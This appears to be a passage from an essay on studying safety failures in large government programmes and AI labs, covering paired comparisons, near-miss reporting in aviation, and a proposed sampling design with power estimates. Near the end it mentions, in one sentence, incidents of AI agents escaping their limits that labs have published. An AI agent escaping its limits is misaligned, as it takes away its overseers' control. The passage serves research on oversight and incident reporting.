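| Large Hadron Collider and Superconducting Super Collider | Technology, scientific field | Funding, CERN's existing tunnel and staff |

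Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars often admit to putting their pairs together after the fact. These four pairs have the same weakness, since anyone who proposes them today already knows how each programme ended. They are better than single cases, but someone could have picked other pairs.

Near misses provide more data. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe how organisations learn from rare events, either by studying the few they have in much more detail or by simulating experience they never had. Asking how a near miss might have ended is a simple form of simulation. But near misses, like Sagan's nuclear alarms, could be evidence of either luck or good safeguards.

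Organisations may also fail to notice which near misses matter. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports their concern that success breeds complacency because managers settle into routines and stop looking for improvements. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI like the one in aviation. It would help most if staff had to report odd events whether or not they seemed dangerous.

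For the AI question, researchers could draw thirty programmes at random from a list of every programme that a government approved between 1940 and 2000, that cost at least 0.05 per cent of national output in its most expensive year, and that handled something capable of killing people outside its staff. They should compile the list from budgets instead of histories, because budgets include programmes that governments later cancelled. One team would record each programme's deadlines, its secrecy and who had the power to stop work, using only documents from before any major accident or success. Another team would record what happened. The first team would still recognise Apollo, but its knowledge of the outcome would be less likely to influence its judgments.

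Disasters would be too rare to use as the main outcome. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 11 and 5 per cent, a researcher would need about 300 drifting projects and 300 others, far more than governments have ever run on this scale. Warnings are much more common. If managers overruled 60 per cent of warnings in programmes with a fixed deadline and 40 per cent in the rest, about 100 warnings from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. In practice, the researcher would need more, because managers tend to treat warnings within one programme the same way.

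The same rules should apply to AI labs. A study would begin with every lab that had trained a model using more than a given amount of computing power, and count incidents at each by the same definition. Much of what outsiders know about AI agents escaping their limits comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because those companies investigated their own incidents and published the results. Unless independent investigators can also examine the labs that publish nothing, those labs will look safest, as the Soviet submarine fleet once did.
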